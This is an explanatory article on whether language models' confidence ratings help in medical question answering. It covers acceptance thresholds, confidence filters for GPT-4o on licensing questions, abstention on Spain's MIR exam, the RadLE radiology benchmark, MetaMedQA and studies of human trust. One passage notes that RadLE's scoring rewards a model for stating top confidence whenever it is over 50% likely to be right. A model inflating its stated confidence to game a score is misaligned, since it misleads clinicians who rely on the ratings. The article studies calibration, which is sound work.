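A confidence rating is useful only if it changes what someone does with the answer. A hospital could use a program that accepts a model's confident answers and sends the rest to a doctor. Researchers can use exam results to estimate how many errors such a program would let through on similar questions. A user could instead read the rating and decide whether to look the answer up. The number of errors that get through then also depends on how users respond to ratings and how much they know about the subject.

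### When to accept an answer

Suppose that accepting a right answer gains a points, accepting a wrong one costs b points, and leaving the question unanswered scores zero. If the answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it is worth on average

p × a − (1 − p) × b

This is above zero when

p > b / (a + b)

On an exam that awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, a candidate should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. That threshold rises to 95% if the loss from an error is 19 times the gain from a right answer.

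The rule requires the actual chance that an answer is right, which can differ from the model's rating. In the Polish gastroenterology test, answers that GPT-5 rated 10 out of 10 were right only 92% of the time. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost 19, a user who accepted those 63 answers would gain 58 points and lose 95, for a net loss of 37. Accepting all 120 answers would lose 200 points, while accepting none would lose nothing. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 83% to 97%, so the results don't show whether a rating of 10 meets a 95% threshold.

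Scoring zero for an unanswered question makes sense on an exam, but in practice someone usually has to answer it another way. If a specialist would answer correctly and the specialist's time costs k points, that option is worth a − k. Accepting the model's answer is then better only when

1 − p < k / (a + b)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 19, a check that deducts 1 point gives the same threshold as before, a 5% risk of error. If the check deducts only a fifth of a point, the acceptable risk falls to 1%.

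Some errors also do more harm than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses 200 radiology questions for which a radiologist labelled any unsafe or high-risk answer options. If a wrong answer loses 3 points when the chosen option is fairly harmless and 99 points when it is dangerous, the confidence thresholds are 75% and 99%. A single cut-off would be too strict for the harmless options or too lenient for the dangerous ones. A confidence rating doesn't solve this because it estimates only how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do.

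### A filter for GPT-4o's answers

We can estimate how a simple confidence filter would perform from the rates Bentegeac and colleagues published for GPT-4o on US licensing questions. GPT-4o got about 2,245 of 2,522 questions right and 277 wrong. The best cut-off for stated confidence was 92, so with ratings in multiples of five, the filter would accept answers rated 95 or 100.

The table compares this filter with one that uses token probability, and with accepting every answer. The last two columns give the total score when a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses either a third of a point, as on the exam described above, or 19 points.

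| Rule | Right answers accepted | Errors accepted | Score, error costs ⅓ | Score, error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2,245 | 277 | 2,153 | −3,018 |
| Filter by stated confidence | 1,481 | 72 | 1,457 | 113 |
| Filter by token probability | 1,773 | 36 | 1,761 | 1,089 |

Both filters do worse than accepting every answer when the penalty for errors is mild, because they discard hundreds of right answers to avoid errors that carry little penalty, but they do much better than accepting every answer when the penalty is severe. Filtering by token probability accepts half as many errors as filtering by stated confidence, and about 290 more right answers.

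The filters would probably do slightly worse on new questions, since the cut-offs were set using these same answers. The published 95% intervals run from 55 to 86 accepted errors for stated confidence and from 24 to 47 for token probability, so the small positive score for stated confidence could easily be negative.

The cut-offs also suit a particular balance between the harm of accepting a wrong answer and the benefit of accepting a right one. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest difference between the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. This choice is best when the total benefit of accepting all the right answers would equal the total harm of accepting all the wrong ones. GPT-4o had about eight right answers for every wrong one, so its cut-off is best when the harm of a wrong answer is about eight times the benefit of a right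 one. Someone who considers errors more harmful than that might prefer a stricter cut-off, but the only stricter option with GPT-4o's stated confidence would be to accept just the answers rated 100.

A filter is worth using only if the decision rule's accuracy threshold falls between the accuracy of the answers the filter rejects and the accuracy of those it accepts. GPT-4o was right on 79% of the answers it rated below the confidence cut-off and 95% of those it rated above it. Users should therefore accept both groups if the threshold is below 79%, and neither if it is above 95%. Filtering by token probability is useful for a wider range of thresholds, from 66% to 98%.

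For the other eight models, stated confidence fell short of a 95% threshold at the chosen cut-offs, with only 58% to 84% of the more confident answers correct. When token probability was used instead, Llama 3.1-70b reached 96%, GPT-4 reached 94%, and the other six were between 73% and 85%.

The benefit of a filter also depends on the accuracy of whoever reviews the rejected answers. The stated confidence filter rejects 969 of GPT-4o's answers, of which 764 are right. A reviewer who replaced all 969 with their own answers would have to be right about 79% of the time to match GPT-4o. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time would raise the combined accuracy from 89% to about 93%, or to about 96% with the token probability filter. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 97% with the stated confidence filter, because the filter accepts 72 wrong answers that the reviewer would never see.

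Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, describe a similar limit for repeated answers. They tested seven open models and found that disagreement between a model's answers was a useful warning but could not reveal errors that the model repeated confidently. They recommend using disagreement to decide which answers to review first, but never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct. The same advice applies to stated confidence on licensing exams.

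### The Spanish residency exam

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, so a model could score higher by leaving blank the questions it is least sure of. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the MIR, the national exam that ranks doctors competing for specialist training posts in Spain. A right answer scores three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%.

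The researchers tested four open models that a hospital could run on its own hardware: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a Gemma version with additional medical training. The test used 1,552 four-option questions from the eight exams of 2018 to 2025. The models answered in Spanish with only the number of an option. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability each model assigned to that number, not as a rating the model wrote.

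The researchers could not compare these probabilities directly with the 25% threshold, because the highest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is never below 25%. Instead, they sorted the model's answers on the other seven exams into ten equal groups by confidence. They then estimated each answer's chance of being right from the accuracy of the group that matched its confidence. If that accuracy was below 25%, the model would leave the question blank.

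The abstention rule answered every question in all 32 combinations of model and exam, so it did not improve any scores. In the ten groups used for the estimates, even the least confident tenth of answers was right between 29% and 47% of the time. If each model had skipped the tenth of questions it was least confident about on each exam, its score would have fallen in 28 of the 32 cases and risen by at most 3.7 points in the other four.

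The confidence was still informative, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.80. Using it to skip questions gained nothing because the penalty for a wrong answer was so small. The last two columns of the table show how each model's score per 100 questions would change if it skipped the tenth of questions it was least confident about. The first uses the real penalty, a third of the credit for a right answer, and the second uses a penalty equal to the full credit. These changes are calculated from the published accuracies.

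| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of least confident tenth | Change, penalty ⅓ | Change, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 0.80 | 38.7% | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 0.80 | 44.5% | −2.6 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 0.80 | 36.8% | −1.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 30.3% | −0.7 | +3.9 |

With the larger penalty, the threshold rises to 50% and all four models gain by leaving those questions blank, even though their confidence and answers are the same in both columns. A finding that abstention does not help is therefore weak evidence about a model's self-assessment unless the penalty is large enough to make abstention worthwhile. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues make this argument and add that a wrong recommendation in a clinic can do far more harm than a referral.

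Their account of what the models could still gain is less convincing. A model that handed in only its right answers would score 8.1 to 12.7 points more per 100 questions, and they say only a more accurate model could gain those points. But a model with the same accuracy could gain some of them if its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, because it could then withhold groups of answers that are right less than 25% of the time.

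Medical training can change a model's confidence without making that confidence more useful, as a comparison of Gemma and MedGemma shows. MedGemma's average confidence was 4.7 percentage points lower than Gemma's, which reduced its calibration error by 0.026, but its AUROC differed by only 0.002 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.028). It also got 2.3 percentage points fewer questions right, which lowered its score by about three points per 100 questions. A hospital would be mistaken to take MedGemma's lower confidence as a sign of better self-assessment.

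Memorisation probably doesn't explain the AUROCs. All four models were released before doctors took the 2025 exam in January 2026. The models' AUROCs on that exam were between 0.81 and 0.87, at least as high as on the older exams.

A model's confidence in an answer is also a poor guide to whether its explanation is sound. On 108 of the older questions, the researchers compared the models' reasons for rejecting wrong options with doctors' published comments, using another language model as the judge. Between 13% and 38% of the models' right answers came with at least one unsound reason. Neither token probability nor stated confidence was noticeably lower for these answers. The judge made some errors that inflated the percentages, and no doctor checked its grading. Still, someone who uses a model to study for an exam relies on its explanations as well as its answers, so a confidence rating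 for the answer alone is not enough.

The study does not show whether abstaining based on stated confidence would work on the MIR. For it to work, stated confidence would have to identify groups of answers that are right less than a quarter of the time. This seems unlikely, because stated confidence usually separates right from wrong answers less well than token probability does. The study also leaves out larger models and models that reason before answering.

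### Radiology cases with an "I don't know" option

A benchmark with a larger penalty gives a different result. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to compare AI models with radiologists. It is not a licensing exam. RadLE 2.0 also measures confidence. It has 200 cases, and its makers at Ashoka University in India have tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

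The models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

A right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be right, twice the threshold on the MIR. The makers say several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often, particularly open models and those trained for medicine, which tried to answer almost every case. Given the 50% threshold, those models must have given many confident diagnoses in cases where they were right less than half the time.

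The total score doesn't show how much, if any, of the radiologists' lead over the models came from confidence that tracked correctness better, rather than from more correct answers. At ten points a case, a model that always answered with full confidence would score 760 with 138 right and 62 wrong. A model that got 88 right and 12 wrong with full confidence, and answered "I don't know" on the other 100, would get the same score. The second model is much safer to rely on, although it diagnoses fewer cases.

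However, the separate results suggest that accuracy is only part of the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but Claude Fable 5 scored highest when confidence counted. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third measure, how well a model hands uncertain cases to a specialist. The ranking therefore depends on whether a hospital cares more about getting correct diagnoses or avoiding confident errors.

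The scoring may also discourage honest ratings. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, and higher confidence raises both amounts, a model scores best on average by stating the highest confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The Brier score avoids this by rewarding honest ratings. The Decoder describes the points only for high confidence, so the lower levels may work differently. The makers have announced a full scientific paper, which should clarify how the levels are scored.

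### Questions without a right answer

Licensing exams seldom test whether a candidate recognises an unanswerable question, because examiners try to remove such questions. But a patient's case can lack the information needed for a diagnosis, and a user needs the model's confidence to fall when it does. In *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive, King's College London researcher Maximin Lange says that models gave the same numerical confidence to recommendations in unfamiliar situations as in textbook cases.

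*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a test that adds confidence scores to multiple-choice medical questions. Some of the questions have no correct option, and others can't be answered from the information given. All twelve models tested had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing.

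A newer model did considerably better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint, repeats the test on 1,373 questions with GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Each model gave an answer, a numerical confidence and a judgement of whether it needed more information. The table's last two rows give the share of each kind of question that the model classified correctly.

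| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Brier score of a constant | 0.246 | 0.128 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.82 is higher than the 0.70 that Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o's stated confidence. With about 207 wrong answers, its margin of error is about 0.03 either way, so chance does not explain the difference. If the ratings for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, rechecking the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence would find a little over half of the errors, while rechecking a random fifth would find about a fifth of them. This is a rough estimate because many ratings are probably tied.

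This is good evidence that stated confidence can be useful on medical multiple-choice questions, but it may overstate how well GPT-5.5's confidence would track correctness on an ordinary licensing exam. MetaMedQA mixes normal exam questions with altered ones, so some of the AUROC may come from the model telling the two kinds apart, as could also happen on ConfidenceBench. The preprint's abstract gives no separate AUROC for the normal questions.

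GPT-5.5 failed to recognise about a third of the questions with a missing answer and nearly half of the unanswerable ones, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. A user who took high confidence as a sign that a question had an answer would often be misled.

Another approach is to have the model ask for missing information instead of rating its answer. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Lange and colleagues developed a framework for this called BODHI. It raised the share of cases in which a model asked an appropriate question from less than 8% to 97% for one model and from zero to about 74% for another. They have tested it only on written cases, and a higher rate of questions doesn't show that the final advice improved.

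### How people judge a model's answers

A program can apply a confidence cut-off exactly, but a person may ignore a confidence rating or give more weight to how the answer is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could tell from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. The 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no expertise in the subjects.

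Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, but no confidence percentage, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general benchmark. GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions without answer options. The researchers measured each model's confidence with token probabilities. For trivia, this was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was right.

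| Model and questions | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' usual explanations did little to help people identify errors, even though the models' token probabilities contained much more information. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Their estimates did little better than chance, much like the models' stated confidence on many licensing exams.

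The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, whereas on an ordinary exam most of it would be high. The printed formula for AUROC also gives no credit for ties. If the researchers used it as printed, it would lower people's figures more than the models', because people tend to give round numbers, which produce more ties.

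In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. People gave much lower estimates when the explanation expressed doubt. They gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

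The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probability. Without running a new experiment, they selected responses from the second experiment in which the two matched, such as those where an explanation that expressed doubt accompanied a low probability. In these responses, people's estimates were closer to the actual accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than in the first experiment.

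Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need to know the right answer or have a way to find it, and these participants had only the model's explanation and their own knowledge.

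A doctor may be able to make better use of the same warning, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test experts. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject higher were not clearly better at judging the model's answers, although few were likely to be specialists.

The study also did not test numerical confidence ratings written by the models. The researchers told the models which level of certainty to express. But overconfident ratings are still a practical concern, because the wording affected people's trust. If users respond to "95% sure" as they did to "I am sure", a model that gives this rating to nearly every answer will raise their trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

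### What exam results cannot show about users

Exam results can show how many wrong answers come with high stated confidence, how many right answers a confidence cut-off would reject, and whether any group of answers is accurate enough to accept without a check. They cannot show whether a doctor would notice the stated confidence, check less carefully when it is high, or reject a right answer when it is low. They also cannot show whether users would get answers as accurate as the model usually gives.

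Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study in which 1,298 people assessed ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model did noticeably worse than the model did alone. Even a well-calibrated confidence rating for the model's own answer could therefore be too high for the conclusion a user reaches after talking with it.

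Doctors can benefit more from a model's help. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a trial in which Pakistani researchers randomly assigned 58 physicians to work on six written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model averaged 71.4% on a scale of diagnostic reasoning, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The model alone scored even higher overall, but physicians using it did better than it did in about a third of cases. In those cases, the physicians presumably corrected or added to the model's answers. A good confidence rating is supposed to help them do that.

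The trial compared having a model with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a confidence rating would have helped. To find out, researchers would need to give all the doctors the same answers from the same model and show the ratings to only half of them. They would also need to count accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately, because a rating that made doctors more suspicious of every answer would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.
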